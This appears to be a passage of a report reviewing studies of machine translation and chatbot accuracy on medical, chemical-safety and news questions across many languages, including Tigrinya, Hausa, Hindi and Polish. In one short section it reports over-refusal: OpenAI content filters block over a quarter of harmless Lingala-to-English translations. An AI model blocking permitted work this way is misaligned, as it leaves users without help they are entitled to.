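A person who reads the language is a better back-translator than the system that produced the text. Jue (2026), an emergency physician at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, ran a small check of this kind with the hospital's interpreters. They translated phrases from ChatGPT and Google Translate back into English without seeing the original. In Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali, both tools had produced nonsensical phrases and invented words.

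Jue's written account does not give the number of phrases, the share with errors or the version of ChatGPT, so it is closer to a set of case reports than to a measurement. It does add a chatbot and a third language to the evidence, and it comes from a hospital that treats patients who speak these languages. Jue recommends that staff either go through discharge instructions with a qualified interpreter in front of the patient or send the instructions to professional medical translators.

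### Thirty-six languages in 2026

Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested more languages and newer systems, but in less depth. They used 2,100 sentences from TICO-19, a collection of mostly medical and pandemic-related text that researchers and aid organisations created in 2020. They translated the sentences between English and 36 languages, in both directions, with Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and five language models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

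Bansal and colleagues scored the output automatically by comparing it to a human translation. BLEU measures how many words and short word sequences the two share. ChrF++ also counts short character sequences, which makes it fairer to languages whose words change form a lot. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The researchers called a translation usable if it scored above 30 on BLEU and above 45 on chrF++, and borderline if it passed only one threshold.

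For widely spoken languages such as French, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, at least one system was usable in each direction, to and from English. The results were much worse for the languages that Translators without Borders, an aid organisation, had made a priority. About half had fully usable translations into English, but only Khmer and Lingala had usable translations from English. Dinka, Kanuri, Kinyarwanda, Nigerian Fulfulde and Eritrean Tigrinya had no usable system in either direction. The two dedicated translation services usually beat the language models in the priority languages, although GPT-5.4 and Gemini beat both services at translating Ethiopian Tigrinya into English.

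The difference between directions matters for assistants that translate both questions and answers. The best chrF++ score for Amharic was 61 for translation into English but only 36 for translation from English. Such an assistant might translate an Amharic question quite well, produce a good answer in English, and then mistranslate that answer into Amharic. The Kinyarwanda results do not prove that the Rwandan assistant is unsafe, since its developers may use a different translation system, but they are a good reason to test its translation from English separately.

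Some systems left sentences untranslated. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 45 percent of the sentences it was asked to translate into Dinka, often explaining that it did not know the language well enough, and Gemini returned nothing for 55 percent. This doesn't help someone who needs medical advice, but they can tell that they haven't received any. OpenAI's content filters also blocked harmless sentences, including more than a quarter of the translations from Lingala into English with each of the three GPT models and about 5 percent of those from Hausa.

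### Why a usable translation can still be dangerous

Automatic scores barely register a single wrong noun. Suppose a translation of a 20-word sentence matches the human version except for one word near the middle. The two share 19 of 20 single words, 17 of 19 pairs, 15 of 18 triples and 13 of 17 sequences of four. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these four shares:

(19/20 × 17/19 × 15/18 × 13/17)^(1/4) ≈ 0.86

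The translation therefore scores about 86, even though the one wrong word could be "insecticide". On the scale that Bansal and colleagues take from Google's documentation, translations that score over 60 are often better than human ones.

This mismatch occurred in the Amharic test, where Nigatu and colleagues calculated a BLEU score of 47.82 for translations of the WHO sentences, a score that counts as high quality on the same scale. Yet they found more than a third of the WHO translations inadequate across the two languages. "Usable" in the crisis study is best read as "good enough to understand", and an understandable translation can still give a patient a dangerous instruction.

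Bansal and colleagues compared their thresholds with human judgement, but only for translations into English and not out of it, where the results were worst. Four people rated sample translations from Dinka, Eritrean Tigrinya, Lingala and Hindi on a five-point scale. Their ratings closely tracked both automatic scores, and suggested that the chrF++ threshold was about right and the BLEU threshold slightly too strict. The comparison is based on only seven sets of translations.

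The crisis study gives better evidence of how quickly results go out of date. Bansal and colleagues tested Google and Microsoft on the same sentences in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Google's chrF++ score for Somali into English went from 58 to 37 and then to 59. Microsoft's score for English into Pashto fell from 47 to 38 and was still only 39 in 2026. So a single test of Google Translate with no translation date cannot establish how the service performs today. It may now translate the Tigrinya word for antibiotics correctly, which a Tigrinya speaker could quickly check.

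Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 are small, cheap models, and Bansal and colleagues switched off reasoning in GPT-5.4 because reasoning made the model slow and expensive and often left the output blank. Larger models might do better, but an aid organisation translating thousands of messages might not be able to afford them.

### Correcting terms with a glossary

Nigatu and colleagues recommend collecting translations of medical terms to supply the words that translation systems lack. Merx, Suominen and colleagues (2025), in *TULUN*, had already built a tool based on this idea. They worked with Maluk Timor, a health organisation in Timor-Leste that translates training material for nurses and community health workers from English into Tetun, the country's lingua franca. Maluk Timor had a glossary of 2,698 medical entries and 1,018 previously translated sentences, but no way to make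 a translation system use them.

TULUN first uses an ordinary translation system to produce a draft. It then searches the glossary for words and two-word phrases from the English text, and searches past translations for similar sentences. A language model corrects the draft using the search results. The user can see the retrieved glossary entries and translations, and can add or fix an entry without retraining anything. One correct entry for "antibiotic" could therefore help with every later leaflet that uses the word.

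Merx and colleagues tested the tool on 451 of Maluk Timor's sentences, which they kept out of the material it could search. MADLAD-400, an open translation model, drafted the translations, and Gemini 2.0 Flash corrected them. The corrections raised the chrF++ score by 12.09 points, from 35.78 to 47.87. When a weaker system, OPUS-MT, wrote the drafts, the score rose by 18.26 points but reached only 34.27.

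Much of the gain came from using a stronger model. Gemini with only ten example translations scored 44.59, and the full procedure added about 3.3 points. These results do not separate the effect of the glossary from that of the past translations.

A glossary can also make a translation worse. In a test on general text in six other languages, the tool improved on the draft in five, but in Rundi, a language of Burundi, it scored 1.34 points lower than the draft. When Merx and colleagues removed the glossary, the score rose slightly above the draft's. They found that the model had used glossary entries to make incorrect changes.

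Nobody labelled the Tetun translations for clinical risk, so the number of dangerous errors TULUN removed is unknown. An automatic score is a poor guide because correcting one noun barely changes it. The approach is promising for errors like the Tigrinya one, where a known English term needs a known equivalent. Helping someone who asks about a poison by its market name would require a different glossary, with entries from the local language into English, and somebody would have to collect the names first.

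### The insecticide example in the United Nations report

The United Nations panel also reports three of the Tigrinya errors: smallpox translated as syphilis, gonorrhoea as diabetes, and intravenous antibiotics as intravenous insecticides. All three match the results of Nigatu and colleagues. For the antibiotics error, the panel shortened a sentence by Nigatu and colleagues, who had reworded the hospital's sentence.

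The panel attributes the errors to "machine translation" without naming Google Translate, and it comes directly after a paragraph on generative AI, so a reader could easily assume that a chatbot made the errors. It also doesn't mention that the researchers had selected difficult sentences. Its warning that such mistranslations can be life-threatening is fair for the antibiotics error, which Nigatu and colleagues rated that way, but they published no such rating for the other two.

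The example lost more detail when it reached the press. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, credits the panel and writes that machines have mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides and confused disease categories. This is accurate, but she names neither the language nor the system, so a reader has to trace the claim back two steps to check it. She uses the example to argue that safety tests of leading models rarely include the relevant languages, and it is a reasonable illustration.

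The panel quotes the instruction as something a patient has been told, so a reader could think that a patient received it, but neither the panel nor Orembo claims this. Nigatu and colleagues ran the sentences through Google Translate themselves, and they do not report that anyone was given insecticide or read that they had been.

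## The same factual question in several languages

Inuwa-Dutse reported no English test to compare with his Hausa one. In a paired test, researchers translate a set of questions with known answers, give both versions to the same model and compare the results question by question. If the translations are faithful, only the language changes, so a difference in accuracy should come from the language.

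### Measuring a gap with paired questions

Suppose a researcher asks a model 400 health questions in English and then asks them again in a language X. The model gets 90 percent right in English and 80 percent right in X. In this invented example, the questions fall into four groups:

| | Right in X | Wrong in X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 304 | 56 | 360 |
| Wrong in English | 16 | 24 | 40 |
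| Total | 320 | 80 | 400 |

The gap comes from the 72 questions that the model got right in only one language. It got 56 right only in one language and 16 only in the other, so the gap is (56 − 16)/400, or 10 percentage points. The 304 questions it got right in both languages and the 24 it got wrong in both have no effect on the gap.

A different 400 questions would have given a slightly different gap. To estimate how different, let *b* be the number right only in English, *c* the number right only in X, and *n* the total. The standard error of the gap is:

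√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(72 − 4) / 400 ≈ 0.0206

The gap is 10 points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 4 points (1.96 times the standard error).

Without pairing, the margin would be wider. If the researcher had asked 400 questions in English and 400 different ones in X, and got the same two scores, the standard error would be:

√(0.9 × 0.1/400 + 0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.025

That makes the margin 4.9 points, and it would take about 588 questions in each language to bring it down to 4. This is because some questions are hard in any language. If the two languages get separate sets, one set may contain more of the hard questions by chance, and the difference looks like a language gap. In a paired test, each hard question appears in both languages, so much of that chance difference cancels out.

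A researcher can also use McNemar's test to check whether chance alone could explain the gap. If language made no difference, each of the 72 questions would be equally likely to fall in the "only English" group or the "only X" group. A split at least as uneven as 56 to 16 would then happen only two or three times in a million.

The margin doesn't account for bad translation. If a translator garbles 20 of the 400 questions, the model may miss all 20 in X, which would widen the gap by as much as 5 points. Some of the 72 disagreements would have appeared even if the researcher had asked the questions twice in English, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. A translated set also leaves out local questions that nobody thought to ask in English, such as whether fiya-fiya is safe to eat.

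### Health questions in English and Chinese

Early chatbots were much less reliable in some languages than in others. Scientific American's *Chatbots Struggle to Answer Medical Questions in Widely Spoken Languages* reported in 2024 on a Georgia Institute of Technology study whose test framework is called XLingEval. The researchers translated more than 2,000 health questions from English collections into Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, gave unacceptable answers 10 percent of the time in English, 20 percent in Spanish, 23 percent in Chinese and about 45 percent in Hindi. GPT-3.5 also graded the answers, and people checked some of the grades. One of the lead researchers said that translation errors may have caused some of the failures in Chinese and Hindi.

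By May 2025, the gap between English and Chinese had almost disappeared on simple questions. In *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put 150 yes-or-no questions to 11 chatbots, including GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. One question was whether cranberries can prevent urinary tract infections. A bilingual clinical expert translated the questions from English, and a second translated them back as a check.

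The chatbots got 95.3 percent right in English and 93.8 percent in Chinese, a difference of 24 answers out of 1,650. Seven of the 11 did better in English, three did equally well in both languages, and DeepSeek did better in Chinese. When Wu and colleagues told the models to answer as a committee of leading experts, accuracy fell in both languages and was 0.4 percentage points higher in Chinese. The gap between the languages is probably too small to matter much, since its direction changed with the wording of the prompt.

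Wu and colleagues go further and call the effect of language "precisely null", which is too strong. The zero in their main analysis appears to describe only ChatGLM, the baseline model, which got 138 questions right in each language. A separate test across all the models also found no significant effect of language, but that can't rule out a small one.

A single model's results on 150 questions are quite uncertain. If just ten questions are answered correctly in only one of two languages, five in each, the margin of error on the difference between the two scores is already about 4 points. Grok 3 got 146 right in English and 139 in Chinese, a gap of nearly 5 points. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Wu and colleagues found no significant language effect for any individual model. The format also makes high scores easy, since guessing gets about half the questions right.

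The most recent models in these health studies also did well at writing full answers. Cao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, used 36 questions about osteonecrosis, a disease in which bone at the top of the thigh dies and the hip joint can collapse. Orthopaedic specialists adapted the English questions into Chinese. By 1 August 2026, the researchers had collected answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and three Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro. All six could search the web.

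Two orthopaedic specialists rated each answer's clinical accuracy from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written it. The median rating was 5 for every model in both languages. The specialists also found hallucinations, defined as statements that the medical guidelines contradicted or did not support, in 4 of the 216 answers in each language.

Safety differed slightly more between English and Chinese. The specialists found no seriously unsafe answers, but they noted minor safety-related omissions in 8 English answers and 16 Chinese ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 account for the whole increase, each going from one omission in English to five in Chinese. The small changes in the other four models cancelled out.

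That is a reason to test these two models on more questions, but it's weak evidence of a gap in either of them. The strongest evidence would be a model that left something out only in Chinese on four questions and only in English on none. Even if the model had no gap, all four omissions would fall in the same language one time in eight by chance.

An accurate answer may still be hard for a patient to use. None of the six models met the researchers' readability targets in either language. One target for the English answers was a sixth-grade reading level, but the models' typical answers ranged from about grade 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol to grade 19 for Doubao.

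### Patient cases in Polish and nine other languages

Diagnosing a patient from a written case is harder than answering a common health question, and the size of the gap between languages on this task depends heavily on the model. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 30 cases based on real patients, in English and in Polish. Each model had to propose three possible diagnoses, give evidence for and against each, choose further tests, settle on a final diagnosis and decide whether the patient needed to go to hospital. Two physicians scored every answer out of 24, and a third stepped in when they strongly disagreed.

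| Model | English score minus Polish score | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.02 | −2.06 to 2.03 |
| Bielik | 0.35 | −1.70 to 2.40 |
| OpenBioLLM | 2.78 | 0.74 to 4.83 |
| Meditron3 | 4.57 | 2.52 to 6.61 |
| Llama 3.3 | 4.97 | 2.92 to 7.01 |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.73 | 4.69 to 8.78 |

The cases and the scoring were the same for all six models, so neither can explain why Qwen2.5 lost almost 7 points in Polish and GPT-5 lost none. GPT-5 could still have a gap of up to about 2 points in either direction, since 30 cases are too few to measure it more closely.

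A model can have a small gap between languages and still perform poorly in both. Neither Bielik, a model built for Polish, nor GPT-5 showed a detectable gap, but Bielik scored about 11 out of 24 in both languages, while GPT-5 scored about 19. A Polish doctor would therefore get much better answers from GPT-5.

Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues describe their models as the latest versions available in January 2026. At least one, Qwen2.5, was not, because Wu and colleagues had tested its successor, Qwen 3, eight months earlier. The large gaps in Polish are therefore evidence about older open models. People can still download these models, and they may suit a hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own computers.

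The largest of these studies, *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues, 2025), found little difference between languages. It tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and Meditron3-70B, a medical model based on Meta's Llama 3.1, on 4,917 published cases covering 360 rare genetic diseases. The cases were in English, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Spanish and Turkish.

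GPT-4o listed the correct disease first in 19.9 percent of the English cases and in 16.9 to 20.6 percent of cases in the other languages. It listed the disease among its first three in 27.0 percent of cases in English and 25.4 to 28.6 percent in the other languages. It did at least as well in Dutch and Turkish as in English on both measures. Meditron3 listed the correct disease among its first three in 20.9 percent of cases in English and 19.9 to 24.0 percent in the other languages, so it did not generally do better in English either.

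Chimirri and colleagues report statistically significant differences between languages, but with so many cases, even small differences are significant. They call the results "consistent", which treats the differences as too small to matter. That is fair for most of the languages, but less so for Japanese. The percentages leave out cases in which GPT-4o gave no diagnosis, which happened once in English and 247 times in Japanese. Across all cases, GPT-4o put the right disease first 978 times in English and 790 times in Japanese, about a fifth fewer. The difference shrinks to 6 percent when the right disease can be in any of the first three places, so the language would matter less to a doctor who reads the whole list than to one who reads only the first diagnosis.

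The study also made the task as similar as possible across languages. A program wrote each case by filling in sentence templates with terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary for the signs of disease. Medical experts have translated this vocabulary, and an average case used 14 of its terms. The prompts in all ten languages told the models to name the diseases in English. GPT-4o therefore had to recognise standard medical terms in Turkish, but it did not have to understand a patient's own description of her symptoms in Turkish or explain anything to her in that language.

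This design is good for testing whether a model can apply medical knowledge learned mainly from English text to a case in another language. Models largely can in these languages, which is encouraging for doctors who work from structured records. The results are much weaker evidence about conversations with patients.

### News questions in six languages

Chatbots now often search the web before they answer, so their accuracy also depends on what the search finds. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested this at Stanford University with same-day news from six regional BBC services, which publish in English (for the United States and Canada), French (for Africa), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish.

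Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions per service from that day's articles. Each question asked for a specific detail, such as a figure or a place, and had five possible answers. Six models with web search answered all 2,100 questions. The test isn't paired, because each service had its own questions, so part of a difference between languages could come from harder questions.

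Average accuracy was 79.3 percent for Hindi and between 88.9 and 91.3 percent for the other five languages. Every model did worst in Hindi:

| Model | English | Hindi | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 90.0% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0% | 88.0% | 8.0 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9% | 86.0% | 10.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7% | 82.0% | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 75.4% | 13.2 |
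| GPT-4o mini | 74.3% | 54.6% | 19.7 |

The weakest model only partly explains the low average in Hindi. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports an error rate of about 16 percent in Hindi for the other five models, compared with 5 to 8 percent in the other languages.

Some of the difference comes from the topics of the questions. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education news, and the models did worse on these topics in every language. When Suzgun and colleagues compared questions on the same topic, the Hindi gap shrank but did not disappear.

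The study attributes over 70 percent of the errors to searching. Three language models sorted all 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8 percent of them, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material (retrieval failure). In another 32.7 percent, it had found a source on the right topic that gave different details (source divergence). The exact shares are uncertain, because all three models agreed on the cause of only 54.5 percent of the errors.

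One Hindi question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The figure in the BBC Hindi article was 7 percent. A chatbot found a figure of 10 to 12 percent on an English industry website and answered 10. This counts as an error because the answer differs from the article, even if 10 percent is more accurate. Some of the Hindi gap may come from disagreements between Hindi and English sources, but a reader who wants to know what the local press reported would still get the wrong answer.

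The best evidence that search is the problem is that GPT-5 would have scored about the same in both languages without it, with about 58 percent in English and 60 percent in Hindi. Search raised its accuracy by 31 points on the English questions but by only 15 points on the Hindi ones. If GPT-5 had simply been bad at reading Hindi, its Hindi score should have been clearly lower even without search. The comparison is rough because the questions differed between the two languages, and some may have been easier to guess.

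Suzgun and colleagues also point out that models answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Both shares were small, though, with English Wikipedia receiving 3.1 percent of the citations and Aaj Tak, the most cited Hindi-language outlet, receiving 2.2 percent.

All the queries came from servers in the United States. Search engines adjust their results to the user's location, so a person asking the same Hindi question in Kanpur might get more Hindi pages and a better answer. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that this could have exaggerated the models' reliance on English sources. Repeating the test from India would show the size of this effect. The BBC also restricts automated access to its articles, and some companies may respect this more than others. That could hurt Hindi answers more than English ones if fewer other outlets cover the same local story.

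### Questions with a false premise

People often get a detail wrong when they ask a question, and this can reduce a model's accuracy more than a change of language does. Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in each of 100 questions from the English set, added "insufficient information" as an answer option, and gave the questions to four models. For example, a BBC article reported that the White House had started or completed 53 percent of the policies in a conservative plan, according to the Center for Progressive Reform. The altered question asked for the figure according to the Heritage Foundation.

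| Model | Noticed the false premise | Chose the correct option |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

The same four models had scored between 88 and 96 percent on the original questions, but GPT-5 now did barely better than random guessing among six options. Claude often chose the wrong option even though its explanation identified the mistake, so a user who reads the explanation might be better off than the score suggests.

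If a false premise can mislead GPT-5 this often in English, the false premise in the Hausa poison questions may have contributed as much to the errors as the language did. Suzgun and colleagues ran the altered questions only in English, so their test can't show whether the two problems make each other worse. They also chose subtle alterations, and real users' mistakes might be easier to spot.

What a model has been told about the user also affects its accuracy. Suzgun and colleagues cite an experiment by Poole-Dayan and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who gave models a description of the person asking along with each question. Models answered less accurately when the person was described as less proficient in English or as coming from outside the United States, and the effect was stronger for people described as both. The experiment used GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and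 Llama 3, so its results may not apply to current models. Its questions were in English, so it cannot explain why a search in Hindi fails.

### Why the results differ

The studies agree more than their headlines suggest once their designs are side by side.

| Study | Languages besides English | Form of the answer | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Chinese | Yes or no | On for 6 of 11 models |
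| Cao and colleagues | Chinese | Free text | On |
| Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues | Polish | Free text with set parts | None described |
| Chimirri and colleagues | Nine, including Japanese and Turkish | List of diseases, in English | None described |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Five, including Hindi | One of five options | On |

Meditron3's results are the clearest clue to why the studies differ, because two of them tested it. It scored 4.57 points out of 24 lower in Polish than in English, yet it named rare diseases about as well in nine other languages as in English. Polish may be harder for this model than Czech or Turkish, but the difference in tasks could also explain the result. In the Polish study, the gap was most evident in the list of possible diagnoses, the reasons for them and the choice of tests, and less evident in the final diagnosis. The rare-disease study scored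 only disease names. A model could name the right disease in both languages and still explain it badly in one of them.

Multiple-choice questions can hide a gap for a similar reason. On one day in April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same news questions with and without the five answer options. Accuracy fell from 86.9 percent with the options to about 71 percent without them. The drop varied by language, and for GPT-5 in Arabic it was about 32 points. In the main test, which included options, GPT-5 had done almost as well in Arabic as in English. There were only 25 Arabic questions that day, so the 32-point drop could be partly due to chance, but a model that does equally well in two languages on a multiple-choice test may still do worse in one of them when someone types an ordinary question.

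However, free-form answers don't always show a gap between languages. In the hip study, the current models wrote full answers in Chinese that were as accurate as those in English. It probably helped that the models were strong, the disease is widely written about, and Chinese has plenty of medical text.

Very easy and very hard questions both make gaps between languages difficult to see. If a model gets 95 percent right in English, it can do better in another language on only the remaining 5 percent. At the other extreme, GPT-4o failed to put the right disease first in four out of five English cases, so those cases could not contribute to an English advantage.

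Web search can narrow or widen a gap between languages. For a common health question, a search in Chinese will find many pages with the right answer, which may make up for what the model doesn't know. For an accident in an Indian village, the only article with the right detail may be in Hindi, and a search that ranks English pages higher will miss it. Tests with search switched on measure the model and the search engine together, which is what most chatbot users experience, but they don't show how well the same model will do offline on a phone.

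The choice of languages limits all five studies, none of which tested Hausa, Amharic, Kinyarwanda or Khmer. Chimirri and colleagues note that each of their ten languages makes up at least about 1 percent of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text, and English makes up 43 percent. Chinese and Polish also have a large presence on the web, and even Hindi ranks above Bengali in the classification by Joshi and colleagues. The BBC's African service in the news test publishes in French.

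The small gaps in Chinese and Dutch may not extend to low-resource languages, and Wu and colleagues say their result can't be generalised to them. The translation results also suggest larger gaps, since several current systems could not produce usable Kinyarwanda. A paired test in Hausa or Amharic would need only about 400 well-translated questions to reveal a 10-point gap in a current model. For Kinyarwanda, questions that Rwandan health workers ask in their jobs would be a better guide to reliability than any result for Polish.

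## Knowledge of local substances, crops and customs

Questions in a paired test tend to be about things with English names, but a user in northern Nigeria may ask about a powder, pest or dish she knows only by its local name.

### From an unknown name to a dangerous answer

The Hausa rat poison that Inuwa-Dutse asked about is called *shinkafar ɓera*, or "rat's rice", which sounds like food. Wiktionary's entry for *shinkafa* defines it as rice and lists *shinkafar* as its possessed form, and the online *Hausa Dictionary* translates *ɓera* as rat. People who grew up with the name know that it refers to a poison, but neither word indicates this.

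A model could get from such a name to a dangerous answer in four steps:

1. The name is rare in the training text. Traders probably say it far more often than anyone writes it down.
2. Few or no sentences connect the name with aluminium phosphide, so the model does not learn the link. It may have plenty of information about aluminium phosphide, but the question does not bring any of it up.
3. The model falls back on the ordinary meanings of the words, on more common names that look similar, and on the wording of the question. *Shinkafar* suggests food, and so does a question about health benefits.
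4. The model answers in fluent Hausa and does not refuse, because the question looks harmless.

The published answers fit only part of this hypothesis. If gpt-oss-20b had followed the literal meaning, it should have described a kind of rice, but it described a locust. It also described fiya-fiya as a leaf, although nothing in that name obviously refers to one. Both questions assumed that the product is healthy, which may have influenced the answers more than its name did.

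English also has misleading names, such as "sugar of lead", an old name for lead acetate, which is poisonous and tastes sweet. A model is unlikely to recommend it for baking, because many English texts explain what it is.

Inconsistent spelling can make a rare name even rarer. The dictionary writes *ɓera* with a hooked *ɓ*, which is a separate letter in Hausa, but Inuwa-Dutse typed a plain *b*. A tokenizer treats the two spellings as different strings, so the few texts that mention the poison may be divided between them.

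Researchers could test some of these steps directly. To test the first, they could count how often a name occurs in a public training collection. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) did this for quiz topics in the six trillion tokens behind OLMo 3, an open model, and found that 21 percent of the topics occurred fewer than 100,000 times. To test the third step, researchers could invent product names, some containing *shinkafar* and some not, and ask a model what each product is. If the model describes the *shinkafar* products as food much more often, it is relying on the word's literal meaning.

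### Four versions of one question

The four-way test, which uses a product's market name and chemical name in both Hausa and English, can separate several causes:

| Market name, in Hausa | Market name, in English | Chemical name, in Hausa | Chemical name, in English | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | The model does not know the market name |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | Its knowledge does not carry over into Hausa |
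| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Both of these problems |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | It lacks the knowledge in either language |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Right | It fails only when the name and the language combine |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Right | It recognises the name only in Hausa text |

The fifth pattern would support the idea that literal meaning misleads the model. *Shinkafar bera* looks like two everyday words in a Hausa sentence but stands out as a foreign term in an English one, so the model might be more likely to treat it as a product name there. The last pattern is harmless for someone who asks in Hausa, but it would cause problems in a service that translates the question into English and leaves the name untranslated.

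A single product can produce any of these patterns by luck, so the test needs many products. Suppose a model gives the following shares of correct answers (the numbers are invented):

| | In Hausa | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Market name | 30% | 45% |
| Chemical name | 75% | 95% |

Given these four numbers, a glossary would help more than machine translation. Replacing the market name with the chemical name, while leaving the question in Hausa, would raise accuracy from 30 to 75 percent. Machine translation that leaves the market name unchanged would raise it only to 45 percent, and using both would raise it to 95 percent. Translation would help more for a model that knows the names but handles Hausa badly.

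The same numbers can be used to check the literal-meaning hypothesis. Using the market name lowers the score from 95 to 45 in English, a loss of 50 points, and from 75 to 30 in Hausa, a loss of 45. If literal meaning were the main problem, the loss should be clearly larger in Hausa, where the words have their everyday sense, but in this example it is slightly smaller.

The products should include foods as well as poisons. Otherwise a model that calls everything poisonous would get a perfect score. Counting "I don't recognise this, so don't eat it" separately would also help, because that answer is safe but identifies nothing. Hausa speakers may use the English chemical name "cypermethrin", which could let the model draw on its English knowledge and make its Hausa look better than it is.

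A full version of this test for local product names is hard to find. Peinl and Tischler (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Models on German Factual Data*, ran something similar with pictures. They showed open models photographs of animals, celebrities, cars and other subjects, some connected with Germany and some internationally known, and asked in German and in English what each photograph showed. Llama 3.2 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model from Meta, gave these shares of correct answers:

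| Subject | German subject, asked in German | German subject, asked in English | International subject, asked in German | International subject, asked in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 28.1% | 59.3% | 39.2% | 66.7% |
| Celebrities | 11.1% | 9.4% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| Cars | 88.5% | 90.9% | 83.5% | 86.3% |

The model had different problems with German celebrities and German animals. It failed to identify most of the celebrities in either German or English, but asking in English doubled its accuracy on animals such as the chamois. Peinl and Tischler found that the models could often give the scientific or English name of an animal or plant when they could not give the German one. In those cases, the model had recognised the animal or plant and lacked only its German name.

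This is the best direct evidence here that a model can fail to produce the name of something it knows about, and it comes from a language with an enormous amount of text. The task differs from the Hausa case because the models had to name what was in a picture, whereas the Hausa user supplies a name and needs to know what it refers to. Peinl and Tischler also ran the tests in December 2024 and January 2025, on models with at most 38 billion parameters, and used three language models to grade the answers.

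### Hazardous chemicals in English

A model needs to know the names of dangerous substances and what to do about them, but it may lack either kind of knowledge, even in English. *ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025) evaluated six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on a test built around the 1,035 chemicals in the Emergency Response Guidebook, a manual that American emergency crews use after a chemical spill.

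In the first task, the models converted one name or code for a chemical into another. Surana and colleagues drew the 100 chemicals at random. For example, tert-butyl alcohol is also called trimethylcarbinol. Its systematic name is 2-methylpropan-2-ol, its formula is C₄H₁₀O, and its United Nations number, the code on transport placards, is 1120. The models averaged about 91 percent when converting between systematic names, formulas and other structural codes, but only 60.5 percent when converting to or from common names. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, fell from 97.2 to 48.7 percent. GPT-4o scored highest on common names, at 68.0 percent.

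Surana and colleagues suggest that a model can work out a systematic name from rules but must have memorised a common one. They add that synonyms are often rare, ambiguous and specific to a region. This fits the first two steps of the explanation for the Hausa error, but the size of the gap is doubtful. The scoring required an exact match, so a model that gave a correct synonym got no credit. Some questions may also have had more than one defensible answer, since C₄H₁₀O is the formula of diethyl ether as well.

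The common names in the test are ones an American fire crew would encounter. Names used in Kano's markets would presumably be harder, so the score of 60.5 percent is weak evidence of performance on names like fiya-fiya.

Giving useful advice was difficult for the models even when the question identified the chemical. Surana and colleagues asked them for recommendations on topics such as fire, first aid and protective clothing, and used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the answers with the guidebook. GPT-4o scored 52.7 percent, the highest of the six models. When the guidebook gave a number, such as an evacuation distance of 330 feet, the models gave the same kind of number in only 20 percent of cases. GPT-4o's numbers were off by twice the correct value on average, which would be an error of 660 feet for a distance of 330 feet.

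Overestimating an evacuation distance is usually less dangerous than underestimating it. But ChemLLM, a model trained on chemistry, tended to overestimate, and its average error was 120 times the correct distance, a scale at which an evacuation would be impossible to carry out.

The six models also answered 865 multiple-choice questions from practice quizzes on hazardous materials, and GPT-4o again scored highest, at 63.9 percent. All six models are now old, and current ones may do considerably better.

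### Farm chemicals with and without labels

A user who has the packet can photograph it without knowing the product's name. Anastario, Armendáriz-Arnez and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Agrichemical Inventory via Video Documentation and Large Language Model Identification*, tried this on an avocado farm in Michoacán, Mexico, in May 2024. They had little time in the farm's chemical store, so one of them filmed the shelves for 55 seconds. They gave GPT-4o 31 stills from the video, in batches of eight, and asked it in English to sort the products into fertilisers, herbicides, insecticides, fungicides and others.

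GPT-4o got 75 percent of the products right. Checking its list against the video and Mexican manufacturers' websites took about ten hours. Anastario and colleagues attribute the errors to blurred labels, the model's limited knowledge of regional brands and the model's age, but they do not separate these causes. Sharp photographs of every label would help, because blur could not explain any remaining mistakes.

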